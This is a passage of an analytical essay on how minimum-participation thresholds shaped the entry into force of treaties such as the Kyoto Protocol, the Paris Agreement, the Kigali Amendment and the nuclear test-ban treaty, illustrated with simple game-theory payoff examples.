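If either condition is met after its date, that part of the amendment takes effect 90 days after the condition is met. Unlike the original Article 16, neither condition requires the parties to account for a share of consumption, so any 20 or 70 parties are enough. Under the amended Article 4, a state that belongs to the Montreal Protocol but has not accepted the limits on a particular substance counts as a "non-party" for trade in that substance.

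The low first threshold let willing states begin early, and delaying the trade ban until more states have joined avoids most of the loss of trade they would otherwise face. If the ban had started with only 20 members, each would have cut itself off from HFC suppliers and customers in most of the world.

Seventy is about 35 per cent of the Montreal Protocol's nearly 200 parties. In a model with identical states, the tipping point is always above half, so a ban that began with 70 members would start too early. It could still work if those 70 accounted for most of the trade in HFCs, but the condition doesn't require that. This no longer matters in practice, because more than 150 parties have ratified, and the ban now depends only on its start date.

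Splitting the conditions has a drawback. The limits began in 2019 and the trade ban starts in 2033, so for 14 years a state can stay out, let others reduce their emissions and go on trading HFCs with them. But the delay also gives manufacturers time to change their products, and a company building a factory today has reason to consider which markets will be open in 2033.

*Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* finds that the Kigali Amendment sharply reduced HFC emissions among participating states, relative to a weighted average of non-participants' emissions. It finds no such effect for the general climate treaties. The paper attributes the difference to "club reciprocity", in which members can deny a benefit to a state that fails to cooperate, without harming everyone else.

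The trade ban has not begun, so any effect so far must come from states anticipating it. The Multilateral Fund, the availability of substitutes and the narrow range of industries involved could also have made HFCs easier to reduce than carbon dioxide. When the ban starts in 2033, it won't be much of a test of whether it can bring in reluctant states, because most of the world has already joined.

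## The Kyoto Protocol, the Doha Amendment and the Paris Agreement

The Kyoto Protocol has an entry-into-force threshold but no restriction on trade with non-parties. A state that stays out loses nothing under the treaty and still benefits from whatever emission cuts the parties make. Negotiators adopted the protocol on 11 December 1997 as a supplement to the United Nations climate convention of 1992. It limited greenhouse gas emissions from 2008 to 2012, but only for the industrialised states listed in Annex I of the convention. That list includes Russia and other formerly communist countries, but not China or India.

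If states' payoffs resemble those in the five-state prisoners' dilemma, such a treaty has no tipping point, so no entry-into-force threshold will make the remaining states want to join.

### Fifty-five parties and 55 per cent of emissions

Under Article 25, the Kyoto Protocol could enter into force only after at least 55 parties to the climate convention had ratified it, including Annex I states that together produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. Developing countries therefore counted toward the number of parties but not toward the share of emissions.

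UNFCCC (1997), the climate convention's record of the Kyoto conference, contains the official table for this calculation, which uses the emissions that 34 states had reported by the day of adoption. The United States accounts for 36.1 per cent of these emissions and Russia for 17.4 per cent. Ukraine also had a limit under the protocol but is not in the table, so its ratification added nothing to the total for ratifying states.

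| Annex I states that ratify | Share of 1990 emissions | Enough? |
|---|---|---|
| All except the United States | 63.9% | Yes |
| All except the United States and Japan | 55.3% | Yes |
| All except the United States and Australia | 61.8% | Yes |
| All except the United States, Australia and Japan | 53.2% | No |
| All except the United States and Russia | 46.5% | No |

No single state, not even the United States, could have blocked the protocol if all the others ratified. That changed in 2001, when the Bush administration announced that it would not ratify. The other states could then lose only 8.9 percentage points and still meet the threshold. Russia's share was about twice that, so Russia had a veto. Australia also stayed out until 2007, which gave Japan a veto too.

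The clause put no such pressure on the United States, which could refuse to join and still benefit from the others' cuts. Barrett attributes the refusal partly to concern about leakage. Domestic politics also mattered. Ratification needed 67 votes in the Senate, and *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty* (Barrett 2009) calls the Clinton administration's hope of getting them "a doomed strategy".

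### What Russia, Japan and Canada obtained

The 1997 text left many of the operating rules for later. Boisson de Chazournes writes in *Kyoto Protocol to the United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change* that 84 states signed the protocol, but many were reluctant to ratify it before they knew how it would work. Talks on the rules nearly collapsed in December 2000. The American withdrawal made the protocol's supporters more determined, and they completed the rules in Marrakesh in November 2001.

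By then they needed almost every large emitter that was left. Canada, Japan and Russia obtained a generous allowance for carbon "sinks" (forests and soils that absorb carbon dioxide), which let them emit more and still meet their limits. Barrett writes that this made ratification more attractive to them and reduced the cuts the treaty would achieve. Canada, with 3.3 per cent of the emissions in the table, could not have blocked the treaty alone, but Canada and Japan together could have.

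Russia had already secured favourable terms in 1997. The protocol capped its emissions at their 1990 level, and the collapse of Soviet industry had since cut them by about 30 per cent. Russia could therefore sell the unused part of its allowance, which critics called "hot air" because the reductions had nothing to do with climate policy. *Russia and the Kyoto Protocol* (Henry and Sundstrom, 2007) reports estimates from 2001 that these sales could earn between $4 billion and $35 billion a year.

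The American withdrawal made the treaty less valuable to Russia, because the largest likely buyer of its emission allowances had gone. By 2004 another estimate put the possible income from selling them at $150 million to $2 billion a year. But the withdrawal also gave Russia more power to ask for other things in return for ratifying.

Russia's prime minister announced in 2002 that the country would ratify, but it took another two years. In May 2004 the European Union agreed to support Russia's entry into the WTO. It dropped its demand that Russia raise domestic energy prices to world levels, and Russia promised to move ahead with Kyoto, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). On 30 September the Russian government decided to submit the protocol to parliament, which passed it within weeks, as RFE/RL's *Trading Hot Air For WTO Support* recounts.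 Russia ratified in November, and the protocol entered into force on 16 February 2005, more than seven years after its adoption.

President Putin denied that there was a formal bargain, though he said the EU's flexibility would affect Russia's attitude to Kyoto "in a positive way". Henry and Sundstrom conclude that the WTO concession tipped the balance, along with Putin's wish to look like a cooperative partner. An economist at the American group Environmental Defense told them that the group had acted as a go-between, suggesting to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU gave up its demand on gas prices. Environmental Defense was campaigning for ratification, so it had some reason to exaggerate its role, but the account fits the timing.

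Bargaining was only part of the reason for Russia's delay. Putin may also have wanted a dispute over the treaty's effect on economic growth settled before he decided. His chief economic adviser, Andrei Illarionov, argued that Russia could stay within its emissions limit only if its economy grew by no more than 1.25 per cent a year. Most economists disagreed. Environmental Defense calculated that Russian emissions would be at 86 per cent of the permitted level even if the economy doubled in size by 2012.

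The EU did not give in completely either. Putin promised to raise the price of gas for Russian industry from $27 per thousand cubic metres to between $49 and $57 by 2010, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Putin Moves To Back Kyoto Protocol*. The EU may also have wanted Russia in the WTO for other reasons, so its concession is an upper limit on what it gave up to secure ratification.

Whatever Russia received for ratifying, its ratification brought limits on other states into force, including the EU's members, but required no cuts in Russia, whose emissions were already far below its limit. A threshold of 40 per cent would have let the other states go ahead without Russia. Because the treaty had no tipping point, the 55 per cent threshold attracted no further members to justify the extra concessions needed to reach it.

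### Barrett's three tests

Kyoto, Barrett argues, failed all three of his tests for a climate treaty: broad participation, compliance and substantial cuts.

Participation in the Kyoto Protocol was high, but China, India and other developing countries could join without limiting their emissions, and Russia and its neighbours could join with limits well above what they emitted. Russia and Ukraine had limits equal to their 1990 emissions, but in 2005 Russia's emissions were 29 per cent below that level and Ukraine's were 55 per cent below. The United States, which would have had to cut its emissions, did not join.

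Canada is Barrett's main example of non-compliance. It had agreed to cut emissions to 6 per cent below their 1990 level, but by 2005 they were about 30 per cent above that target. The government that ratified the treaty had predicted an overshoot of 45 per cent by 2010. Its successor gave up on the target. In December 2011 Canada announced that it would leave the protocol, which any party could do with a year's notice once the treaty had bound it for three years. The withdrawal took effect in December 2012, about two weeks before Canada's emissions limit expired.

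Other countries could comply without anyone emitting less. Japan's limit was 6 per cent below its 1990 emissions, but in 2006 it emitted over 5 per cent more than in 1990. To help meet its target, it bought allowances that Ukraine would not have used anyway.

Barrett made these assessments in 2008 and 2009, before the period ended. The industrialised countries that stayed in the protocol eventually complied, some by buying allowances, and the recession that began in 2008 helped. This fits his view that emissions trading had made compliance fairly easy, although he also warned that several countries might miss their limits. Canada, which had one of the largest gaps between its emissions and its limit, withdrew before its compliance could be assessed.

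The third test concerns the size of the cuts. Kyoto required industrialised countries to reduce their emissions by about 5 per cent on average, for five years. Barrett points out that global emissions would have kept rising even if every state had joined and complied.

Kyoto's later rules brought in Canada and Japan by granting larger allowances for sinks, which weakened the cuts. The parties also relaxed the original restrictions on emissions trading, which made compliance easier but let countries use more of the surplus allowances. Barrett argues that deeper cuts alone would have driven out more participants or led more of them to break the rules.

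### A penalty that depends on the offender

In 2001 the parties agreed on a penalty for countries that exceeded their limits. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much would have to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period.

Those extra cuts would be subtracted from a limit that the country had yet to accept. If it would otherwise have agreed to a limit of 1,000 tonnes, it could hold out for 1,130, and the penalty would bring it back to 1,000. It could also refuse to join the next agreement, or join and keep exceeding its limits, which would postpone the penalty indefinitely. The penalty would work only if the offender cooperated, whereas under WTO rules an injured country can raise tariffs against the offender.

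The parties could also bar an offender from trading allowances. Barrett doubts they would have used this power against a large country, because some law-abiding parties would always have had a reason to object. Excluding a major seller would have raised the price of allowances and hurt the countries that needed to buy them, while excluding a major buyer would have lowered the price and reduced sellers' income.

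Article 18 of the protocol also required the parties to adopt any binding penalty by amendment, so a country that expected to break its limit could avoid the penalty by not ratifying the amendment. The parties had not adopted such an amendment when Barrett wrote in 2008.

The statistical comparison in *Collective Reciprocity and the Failure of Climate Change Mitigation Treaties* supports his overall verdict on Kyoto. After adjusting for the factors that led states to participate, it finds no distinguishable effect on emissions from Kyoto or from the two later agreements discussed below. This does not prove that the effect was zero, because such a comparison can miss a small reduction, and Kyoto required only small ones.

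### Promises conditional on other countries

Governments have also tried to get the effect of a minimum participation clause by making conditional offers. In 1992 the European Community proposed a tax on carbon and energy if other members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted the same tax. When they refused, it dropped the plan. Before Kyoto the EU offered to cut emissions by 15 per cent if the others did the same, and it settled for 8 per cent. In 2007 it promised a cut of 20 per cent by 2020, and 30 per cent if other industrialised countries matched it.

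The simple theory does not easily explain why the 1992 offer failed. In the five-state example, a high threshold fails because nobody believes that the willing states would give up after one refusal. The European Community did give up its tax, but the threat to do so had not persuaded the others to adopt one. They may have expected Europe to act anyway. They may also have thought that the tax would cost them more than they would gain, even if everyone adopted it. In that case, no threshold could have helped.

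Barrett thinks such offers show that governments see gains from acting together but cannot count on one another to act. It is also hard to compare the effort each offer requires. A cut of 30 per cent from the 1990 level was easier for the EU than for the United States, because the EU's newer members had closed much of their communist-era industry since 1990.

### Doha's late entry into force

The Doha Amendment, adopted in December 2012, set new limits for the years 2013 to 2020. It needed acceptance by three-quarters of Kyoto's parties, or 144 of 192. Unlike the threshold in Article 25, this one did not depend on emissions. According to the *List of Kyoto Protocol signatories*, 147 states had accepted the amendment by October 2020, and it entered into force on 31 December, the last day of the period it governed.

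Most of the states whose acceptance the Doha Amendment needed had no emissions limits under it, so they had little reason either to oppose it or to make time for it in their parliaments. The EU and some other parties with limits applied them before the amendment entered into force. Parties that disliked the new limits, such as Japan and Russia, had refused to take any on, and the threshold put no pressure on them to change their minds.

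*Collective Reciprocity* argues that the amendment's ambition also reduced participation. Its negotiators made the period longer and removed most of the special deals that individual countries had won under Kyoto, so fewer states accepted binding targets. (The paper lists Doha as never having taken effect, which was true on all but one day of the eight years.)

### Paris and its quick start

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 had a double threshold like Kyoto's. It required 55 parties that together produced at least 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. States met the threshold in less than ten months, and the agreement entered into force on 4 November 2016.

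One reason was that the threshold counted the emissions of all countries. China had the largest share, about 20 per cent, so no single state could have blocked the agreement if the others had ratified. Many governments also wanted it in force before the American presidential election that month.

The content of the obligations probably mattered more. Each country sets its own target and must report on its progress, but the agreement does not bind it to meet the target. Barrett wrote in 2009 that the easy way to get countries to join and comply with a treaty is to ask them to change very little. By that reasoning, governments ratified quickly because they had to give up little by joining, so the speed of ratification does not indicate whether they would cut emissions.

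He and Dannenberg tested this arrangement in a game shortly before the agreement, according to Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail*. Players contributed poker chips to a common pot to avoid a "catastrophe", but they knew only a range for the number of chips needed. Before contributing, they agreed on a group target and each pledged an amount. When players could review one another's pledges, they set higher targets and pledged more, but contributed barely more than without the review.

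*Collective Reciprocity* finds something similar among governments. The average target under Paris is well above those under Kyoto and Doha, and the paper suggests this may be because more countries are taking part. But it finds no detectable effect of Paris on emissions. This evidence is weaker than the same finding for Kyoto, because Paris was still recent when the paper assessed it.

Defenders of the Paris Agreement think it needs time. Nathaniel Keohane, president of the Center for Climate and Energy Solutions, told Inside Climate News that it works by getting countries to set targets, monitoring them openly and creating an expectation that they will deliver, and that this process was only just beginning. He could still be right despite the results of the poker-chip game, because a player who breaks a pledge in a laboratory faces some disapproval from strangers, while a government may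 face its own voters and courts. Barrett told Inside Climate News that Paris "is not enough", but he proposed adding narrower agreements on particular industries rather than replacing it.

The United States has left the Paris Agreement twice. President Donald Trump announced the first withdrawal in June 2017. A party can give notice of withdrawal only after the agreement has been in force for that party for three years, and must then wait another year, so the withdrawal took effect in November 2020. President Joe Biden brought the country back in February 2021. Trump began the second withdrawal when he returned to office in January 2025, and it took effect on 27 January 2026, because only the one-year notice period applied. That same month, his administration announced that the United States would also leave the 1992 climate convention.

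The quick entry into force therefore did some good, since it started the three-year waiting period before Trump took office and delayed the first withdrawal. Apart from this delay, the treaty did not penalize leaving. No other state left in 2020, which may mean that the rest were committed to the agreement or that it required too little of them to be worth leaving.

### Montreal and Kyoto compared

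The two protocols came out ten years apart, and both tried to get almost every state to stop using something profitable.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 11 ratifications and two-thirds of world consumption | 55 ratifications and 55% of industrialised states' carbon dioxide emissions |
| Time from adoption to entry into force | 15 months | 7 years |
| Trade measure against non-parties | Ban on the chemicals and products containing them | None |
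| Payments to developing countries | Fund covering the agreed extra costs of compliance | Sale of credits from individual projects |
| Duration of limits | Permanent | Five years |
| Result | Nearly all states joined and phased out most of the chemicals | Few states had to cut, and global emissions kept rising |

Montreal and Kyoto both set thresholds that combined a number of states with a share of the problem, and Montreal's share was higher, so the thresholds do not explain the different results. A government that joined Montreal kept its access to a growing market, and a developing country could also get its costs repaid. Kyoto offered neither benefit, although Russia obtained a trade concession outside the treaty.

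Barrett says the treaties' design made "a huge difference", but he accepts that ozone depletion and climate change were very different problems. Gradual warming will help some countries and hurt others, whereas ozone depletion harms them all. Oil companies also have no obvious advantage in renewable energy like the one CFC makers had in substitutes. Jessica Green, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, told Inside Climate News that the fossil fuel industry's influence on governments, more than free riding among states, is the main obstacle to climate policy.

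But an industry's position can change. Stephen Andersen, who worked on ozone at the US Environmental Protection Agency, recalls that chemical companies opposed the Montreal Protocol until it was signed. At an event he organised before the signing, companies disclosed almost no alternatives to CFCs. After governments signed, the companies found they had more alternatives than they had expected. This was possible only because usable substitutes were within reach.

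HFCs allow a better comparison because negotiators have tried to control them under both designs. Kyoto counted HFCs and carbon dioxide towards the same limit, so a country could meet it without reducing HFCs. According to Barrett, Annex I states' emissions of HFCs and two other kinds of industrial gas rose by 10 per cent between 1990 and 2006, faster than those of any other greenhouse gas.

In developing countries, Kyoto's credits may even have encouraged production. Factories that made a refrigerant called HCFC-22 could earn almost twice as much from credits for destroying a by-product, HFC-23, as from selling the refrigerant. Barrett cites an estimate that rich countries could have saved €4.6 billion by paying for these reductions directly, at a cost of less than €100 million. *Collective Reciprocity* estimates that the Kigali Amendment did much better with HFCs under the Montreal Protocol's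 rules.

The comparison suggests that Kyoto could have done better on industrial gases, even allowing for the better substitutes available by then. It is much weaker evidence about carbon dioxide, because most carbon dioxide comes from power stations, vehicles and buildings whose output never crosses a border. A trade ban like Montreal's would not reach those emissions, and a broad tariff would be less credible. The nature of the problem therefore probably explains more of Kyoto's failure on carbon dioxide than the lack of a trade measure does.

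## Choosing the threshold: numbers, weights and named states

A threshold below the tipping point binds the first members while the remaining states are still better off outside the treaty, but if the threshold is far above that point, entry into force depends on states the treaty didn't need, and any of them can block it.

A high threshold also protects a state that refuses to join. In the trade example where free trade with each partner is worth 3, suppose four states have ratified. If the threshold is three, the treaty is already in force, and the fifth state faces tariffs from all four if it refuses. It gets 13 by refusing and 22 by joining. If the threshold is five, its refusal keeps the treaty from entering into force, so nobody levies tariffs and it gets 17 by refusing and still 22 by joining. With the higher threshold, it loses 5 by refusing instead of 9.

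A state has more bargaining power when it would lose less by refusing to join. Hold-up occurs when a pivotal state, one whose participation the treaty needs to enter into force, uses its position to extract concessions or delay the treaty, as Russia did with Kyoto. The other states may concede anything up to what the treaty is worth to them, even if the pivotal state's own contribution is small.

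A low threshold may put governments off too. An undergraduate paper, *Explaining Variations in Treaty Entry into Force Thresholds* (Diallo, 2014), cites research by Rebecca Johnson, a historian of the nuclear test-ban talks. She found that officials debating ratification at home often look at the threshold to judge whether a treaty is worth joining.

Diallo also classified the thresholds of 74 treaties, calling a threshold demanding if it required particular states or groups of states to ratify. Only one of the 21 human rights treaties had a demanding threshold. The sample is small, but the result makes sense, because a government that bans torture loses nothing if its neighbour still allows it.

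### When one state is larger

Negotiators have to agree on the threshold before any state can ratify, and unequal states may want different thresholds. Weikard, Wangler and Freytag (2015), in *Minimum Participation Rules with Heterogeneous Countries*, modelled this choice for a treaty that any country may join. In their model, requiring every country to ratify would be efficient, but there are also stable outcomes in which the clause lets at least one country free ride. This can happen when that country has bargaining power over the clause.

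A variant of the five-state example shows how. Four states are the same as before, so each gives up 5 to contribute and gets 2 from every contribution. The fifth is larger. Its contribution counts as three ordinary ones and costs it 15, and it gets 4 from every ordinary contribution. The table gives each state's gain compared with having no treaty:

| States that must ratify | Large state | Each small member | Small outsider | All five states |
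|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five | 13 | 9 | – | 49 |
| The large state and any three small ones | 9 | 7 | 12 | 42 |
| The four small states | 16 | 3 | – | 28 |

The large state gains most from a clause that leaves it out. If it can insist on that clause, the small states will accept, because 3 each is better than nothing. They could also pay the large state to join. It needs at least 3 to make up for the free ride it would lose, and its membership is worth 24 in total to the four small states, so the payment could be anywhere from 3 to 24.

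The small states do best if everyone must ratify. This is consistent with Kesternich's survey of climate negotiators, in which small countries with little bargaining power tended to favour large membership requirements. But the small states still have the credibility problem from the earlier example. If the large state refuses, they gain 3 each by going ahead without it, and the large state gets 16 instead of 13.

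In Harstad's *Flexible Integration*, a paper on the European Union, the best rule that treats all members alike combines a minimum participation rule with a mandatory one, under which everyone must take part once enough members want to. This result comes from a model, and negotiators of a new treaty can't copy the mandatory part, since a treaty can't bind a state without its consent. They can come close by letting a large majority of parties tighten everyone's obligations, as the Montreal Protocol does, or by adding a trade measure that makes staying out too costly.

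### A plain count

Five treaties show the main forms a threshold can take:

| Treaty | Condition for entry into force | Text completed | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| High seas agreement | 60 ratifications | June 2023 | January 2026 |
| Hong Kong ship-recycling convention | 15 states, with 40% of world merchant tonnage and enough recycling capacity | May 2009 | June 2025 |
| OECD convention on taxing large multinationals | 30 ratifications and 600 of 999 points | October 2023 | No |
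| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 listed states | September 1996 | No |
| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | 3 named states and 40 others | June 1968 | March 1970 |

The high seas agreement lets its parties create protected areas in parts of the ocean that belong to no state. Article 68 brings it into force 120 days after the sixtieth ratification, which came in September 2025. A plain count like this gives no single state a veto, because if one government refuses, another can take its place.

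The drawback is that every ratification counts the same, so a landlocked state brings the agreement as close to entry into force as China does, although China has the world's largest distant-water fishing fleet. The agreement has no general ban on trade with outsiders, so it probably has no tipping point for the threshold to match. In the model with identical states, the tipping point is always above half, whereas sixty is less than a third of the world's states. The number is better understood as a judgement about how many members the new institutions need to start work.

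The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) shows that a treaty can reach the required number of ratifications without the states needed to carry it out. The convention also needed 60 ratifications and reached that number in November 1993, but almost all of them came from developing countries. The United States, Britain and West Germany had stayed out because they objected to its rules on deep-seabed mining. The convention was due to take effect a year later, and its members faced running a seabed authority without most of the states that could pay for it or mine the seabed. In July 1994 governments adopted a separate agreement that rewrote the mining rules. Most industrialised countries then joined, though the United States still has not.

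### Weights

Negotiators can avoid this by giving more weight to the states that matter most to the problem. The Hong Kong convention sets safety and environmental standards for breaking up old ships, and works only if it covers both the ships and the yards. Article 17 therefore requires at least 15 states whose fleets together make up at least 40 per cent of the world's merchant tonnage. Their yards' highest combined annual recycling volume in the previous ten years must also equal at least 3 per cent of their combined fleet tonnage.

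The recycling condition depends on the members' fleets, so it becomes harder to meet when a country with many ships joins. If the members have 40 per cent of world tonnage, their yards must have handled 1.2 per cent of world tonnage in a year. If they have 60 per cent, the requirement rises to 1.8 per cent. The requirement grows with the fleet because ships from member states may go only to yards that a member has authorised. A convention with many ships and few yards would leave owners with nowhere legal to send them.

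The same rule works like a trade measure. A yard in a non-member state loses potential customers whenever another shipping country joins, so once enough fleets are covered, recycling countries have a commercial reason to join too. But the convention could not have this effect until it entered into force, which required some of the few countries that do most of the recycling to join. Meeting the conditions took 14 years. Bangladesh, one of the largest recyclers, and Liberia, one of the largest ship registries, met the last of them by joining on the same day in June 2023, and the convention took effect two years later.

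Weights can also give one state a veto without naming it. The OECD's convention on taxing multinationals, often called the Amount A convention, would let countries tax part of the profits of the largest companies where their customers are, even if the companies have no offices there. Each country gets points based mainly on how many of these companies have headquarters there, and the convention needs 600 of the 999 points to enter into force. The United States has 486, so all other countries together have only 513.

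This veto has a practical justification. Companies can avoid paying tax twice on the same profit only if their home country gives up some of its claim to tax it. The United States holds about half of the points because many of the companies are American, and a convention without the United States would leave much of its purpose unmet. Lowering the threshold to 500 would have formally removed the veto, but the convention would then have needed nearly every other country with points to enter into force without the United States.

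Governments missed their goal of signing the convention by the end of June 2024, and in January 2025 President Trump declared that the OECD tax deal had no force in the United States. The threshold could not make the American government want to join, but it did protect the other countries, since none of them had to give up its own tax on digital companies for a convention without the United States.

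A state reluctant to join might settle for another kind of protection. *Inducing Cooperation through Weighted Voting and Veto Power*, a theoretical paper on committees whose members cooperate voluntarily, argues for giving extra votes, and in some cases a veto, to the groups with the least incentive to cooperate. This veto applies to later decisions, so offering one to a hesitant state would slow the work of the treaty's institutions but wouldn't let that state stop the treaty from entering into force.

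### Named states

The strictest form is a list of states that must all ratify. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which bans all nuclear explosions, will enter into force 180 days after all 44 states in its Annex 2 have ratified it. According to Reaching Critical Will's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*, these states had nuclear power or research reactors when governments negotiated the treaty. The list therefore includes every state thought capable of building a bomb, along with many that had no intention of doing so.

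Thirty years later, nine of the 44 are missing, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), from the organisation in Vienna that is preparing to enforce the ban:

| Position | States |
|---|---|
| Signed but not ratified | China, Egypt, Iran, Israel, United States |
| Signed and ratified, then withdrew its ratification | Russia |
| Not signed | India, North Korea, Pakistan |

In all, 188 states have signed and 179 have ratified. Tonga became the latest to do both in July 2026, but this brought the treaty no closer to entry into force because Tonga is not on the list. The journal Disarmament Diplomacy called the entry clause the treaty's "Achilles heel".

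A long list of required states can keep a treaty from entering into force even if most of them are willing to ratify. Suppose that each of the 44 has a 95 per cent chance of ratifying, independently of the others. All 44 would then ratify only about 10 per cent of the time, whereas at least 40 would do so 93 per cent of the time. Real decisions aren't independent, because Pakistan watches India and China watches the United States. One ratification might therefore lead to others, but one refusal can also prolong another.

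The number of missing states has risen from eight to nine. Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026) recounts that Russia ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the position of the United States. Until a treaty enters into force, a state can withdraw its ratification without following the treaty's rules on withdrawal.

Naming a state can also provoke it. India had announced that it would not sign, and it saw its inclusion on the list as an attempt at coercion. It blocked agreement on the text at the negotiating conference in Geneva, so the treaty's supporters took it to the United Nations General Assembly, which adopted it by vote. Under the clause, the treaty still could not enter into force without India.

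The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which limits the spread of nuclear weapons, combines a short list of named states with a count. Under Article IX, it needed ratification by its three depositaries (the states that keep its official records), Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States, and by 40 other states. The two superpowers had drafted much of the treaty, so they had little reason to hold it up. Each was also assured that it would not be bound without the other. Both deposited their ratifications on 5 March 1970, the day the treaty entered into force.

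The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's list of states that had to ratify before it took effect left out France and China, which already had nuclear weapons and didn't join until 1992. It also left out West Germany and Japan, two of the states whose nuclear plans most worried the superpowers. Both ratified in the mid-1970s, after the treaty was in force. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, but the treaty could take effect without them.

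The test-ban treaty might not have entered into force even if its list had named only the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear powers, because ratifications from China, Russia and the United States would still be missing. A simple count of ratifications would have brought it into force long ago, but probably without those three. Britain and France, which ratified together in 1998, might then have been unwilling to give up testing permanently. The long list lets states such as India or Egypt block the treaty, but it does not explain why the largest nuclear powers are unwilling to ratify.

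### The test ban before entry into force

States have carried out more than 2,000 nuclear tests since 1945, but fewer than 12 in the past three decades, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (2026). India, Pakistan and North Korea, the three listed states that never signed the treaty, carried out all known tests since it opened for signature in September 1996.

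The treaty does not fully explain this. The Soviet Union last tested in 1990 and the United States in 1992, several years before there was a treaty to sign. Their voluntary moratoria reflected the end of the Cold War, and both countries had less need for new tests after so many earlier ones. The treaty may still have made resuming tests politically harder.

The monitoring network was less certain to exist without the treaty. The completed system will have 321 stations and 16 laboratories in 89 countries. It detects vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and low-frequency sound in the air, and tests the air for radioactive particles and gases. By the end of 2025, 293 of the stations were certified. A preparatory commission runs the network on a budget of about $139 million a year, paid mostly by the states that have signed the treaty.

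Robert Floyd, who heads the organisation, said in an interview with Черненко, *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, that the network can detect an explosion equivalent to 500 tonnes of TNT anywhere in the world. That is about a thirtieth the size of the Hiroshima bomb and half the size the network was designed to detect. Russia hosts 32 of the 337 facilities. It completed the last of them in 2023, around the time it withdrew its ratification, and still sends their data to Vienna.

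The network can't rule out smaller explosions, and the treaty bans those too. Inspectors are supposed to settle such doubts by visiting the site, but they can't until the treaty is in force. In 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries practised an inspection in Namibia. The United States has accused Russia and China of testing in secret, and both deny it. If the tests were small enough, the present system couldn't show who is right.

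Floyd also argues that the 188 signatories have already committed themselves not to test. A signatory's duty not to defeat a treaty's purpose lends this argument some support, but the United States may have ended its duty when the first Trump administration said it would not seek ratification. The Biden administration reversed this position, though only on paper, according to Kommersant. States that have ratified could also argue that, after thirty years, entry into force has been "unduly delayed", which would end their duty as well.

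The moratorium depends more on what each nuclear power expects the others to do. In October 2025 President Trump announced that the United States would resume testing, saying it had to keep up with Russia and China. Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare* reports that Russia has promised not to test as long as the United States doesn't, but says it would take "proportional" countermeasures if any country did. Floyd warns of a domino effect. These statements suggest a coordination game with two stable outcomes, in which either nobody tests or everybody does. Many governments at a 2025 conference on the treaty said that moratoria are no substitute for a legal ban. One reason is that a government can end a moratorium by announcement, without giving advance notice or submitting to an inspection.

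### Starting without the missing states

Provisional application lets willing states apply a treaty before it meets its threshold. The best-known case is the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, which 23 governments negotiated in 1947. It needed acceptance by governments with 85 per cent of the group's trade to enter into force fully, which it never received. Governments applied it provisionally from 1948 until the WTO took over in 1995.

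The arrangement lasted 47 years. Governments had to follow many of the rules only as far as their existing laws allowed, and they could leave on 60 days' notice. Those terms made the arrangement easy to start, but they weakened the obligations and left states with little reason to complete the formal process. In a treaty meant to prevent free riding, early members that apply the rules provisionally also give up the protection of the threshold, because they contribute before they know whether enough others will.

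The test-ban treaty avoids much of this problem because its signatories share the cost of monitoring, which is useful even if some states never ratify. Any group of states could do the same with research, reporting or mutual inspections, and leave the more burdensome obligations for later.

Another remedy is to let states waive the threshold. The Treaty of Tlatelolco (1967) bans nuclear weapons in Latin America and the Caribbean. To bring it into force, every state in the region had to ratify it, and all the nuclear powers and outside states with territories there had to promise to respect the ban. But a state could waive these conditions for itself when it ratified, and be bound at once towards the others that had done the same. By April 1969 eleven states were bound in this way, enough to set up the treaty's agency.

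Brazil and Chile ratified without a waiver, so the treaty did not bind them until 1994, after Argentina had joined. Cuba was the last state to join, in 2002. The waiver let cautious states insist on the full conditions without delaying the rest. It worked partly because most of the early members had no nuclear weapons programme to give up. In the five-state dilemma, two states that waived the threshold and contributed would get 4 each, compared with 5 if they had waited. A waiver is therefore most useful where states lose little by acting early.

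Negotiators can also bring a treaty's obligations into force in stages, as with Kigali's separate thresholds for its limits and its trade ban. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 used a fixed delay instead. It needed 65 ratifications, from any states, and its ban on trading certain chemicals with non-parties began three years after entry into force. The sixty-fifth ratification came in October 1996, and the treaty entered into force 180 days later. The United States ratified four days before that date. Otherwise it would have had no seat on the governing council at the start, and American chemical companies stood to lose export sales.

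The same Geneva conference negotiated the chemical weapons convention and the test-ban treaty, but American senators faced different choices because the thresholds differed. The chemical weapons convention would take effect even if they rejected it, whereas the test-ban treaty, which they rejected in 1999, could not take effect without the United States. Only the chemical weapons convention was about to put the United States at a disadvantage for refusing. The two votes also differed in other ways, including doubts in 1999 about whether the United States could maintain its weapons without testing.

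### Deadlines and replacement treaties

A treaty can set a deadline after which a lower threshold applies. The Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement that twelve countries signed in February 2016, was to enter into force once all twelve had ratified it. If they hadn't done so within two years, six would be enough, provided they produced 85 per cent of the group's economic output. After the deadline, small members such as Brunei could no longer block the agreement on their own, but the United States, with about 60 per cent of the output, and Japan, with slightly more than 15 per cent, each still could.

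The United States withdrew in January 2017. The other eleven countries then signed a new agreement without it, as the four willing states could in the five-state example. The new agreement needed only six ratifications and entered into force in December 2018. The eleven also suspended 22 provisions, many of which they had accepted only to satisfy the United States. Replacing the trade agreement was easier than replacing a climate treaty would be, because countries that lower tariffs for one another don't have to share the benefits with outsiders.

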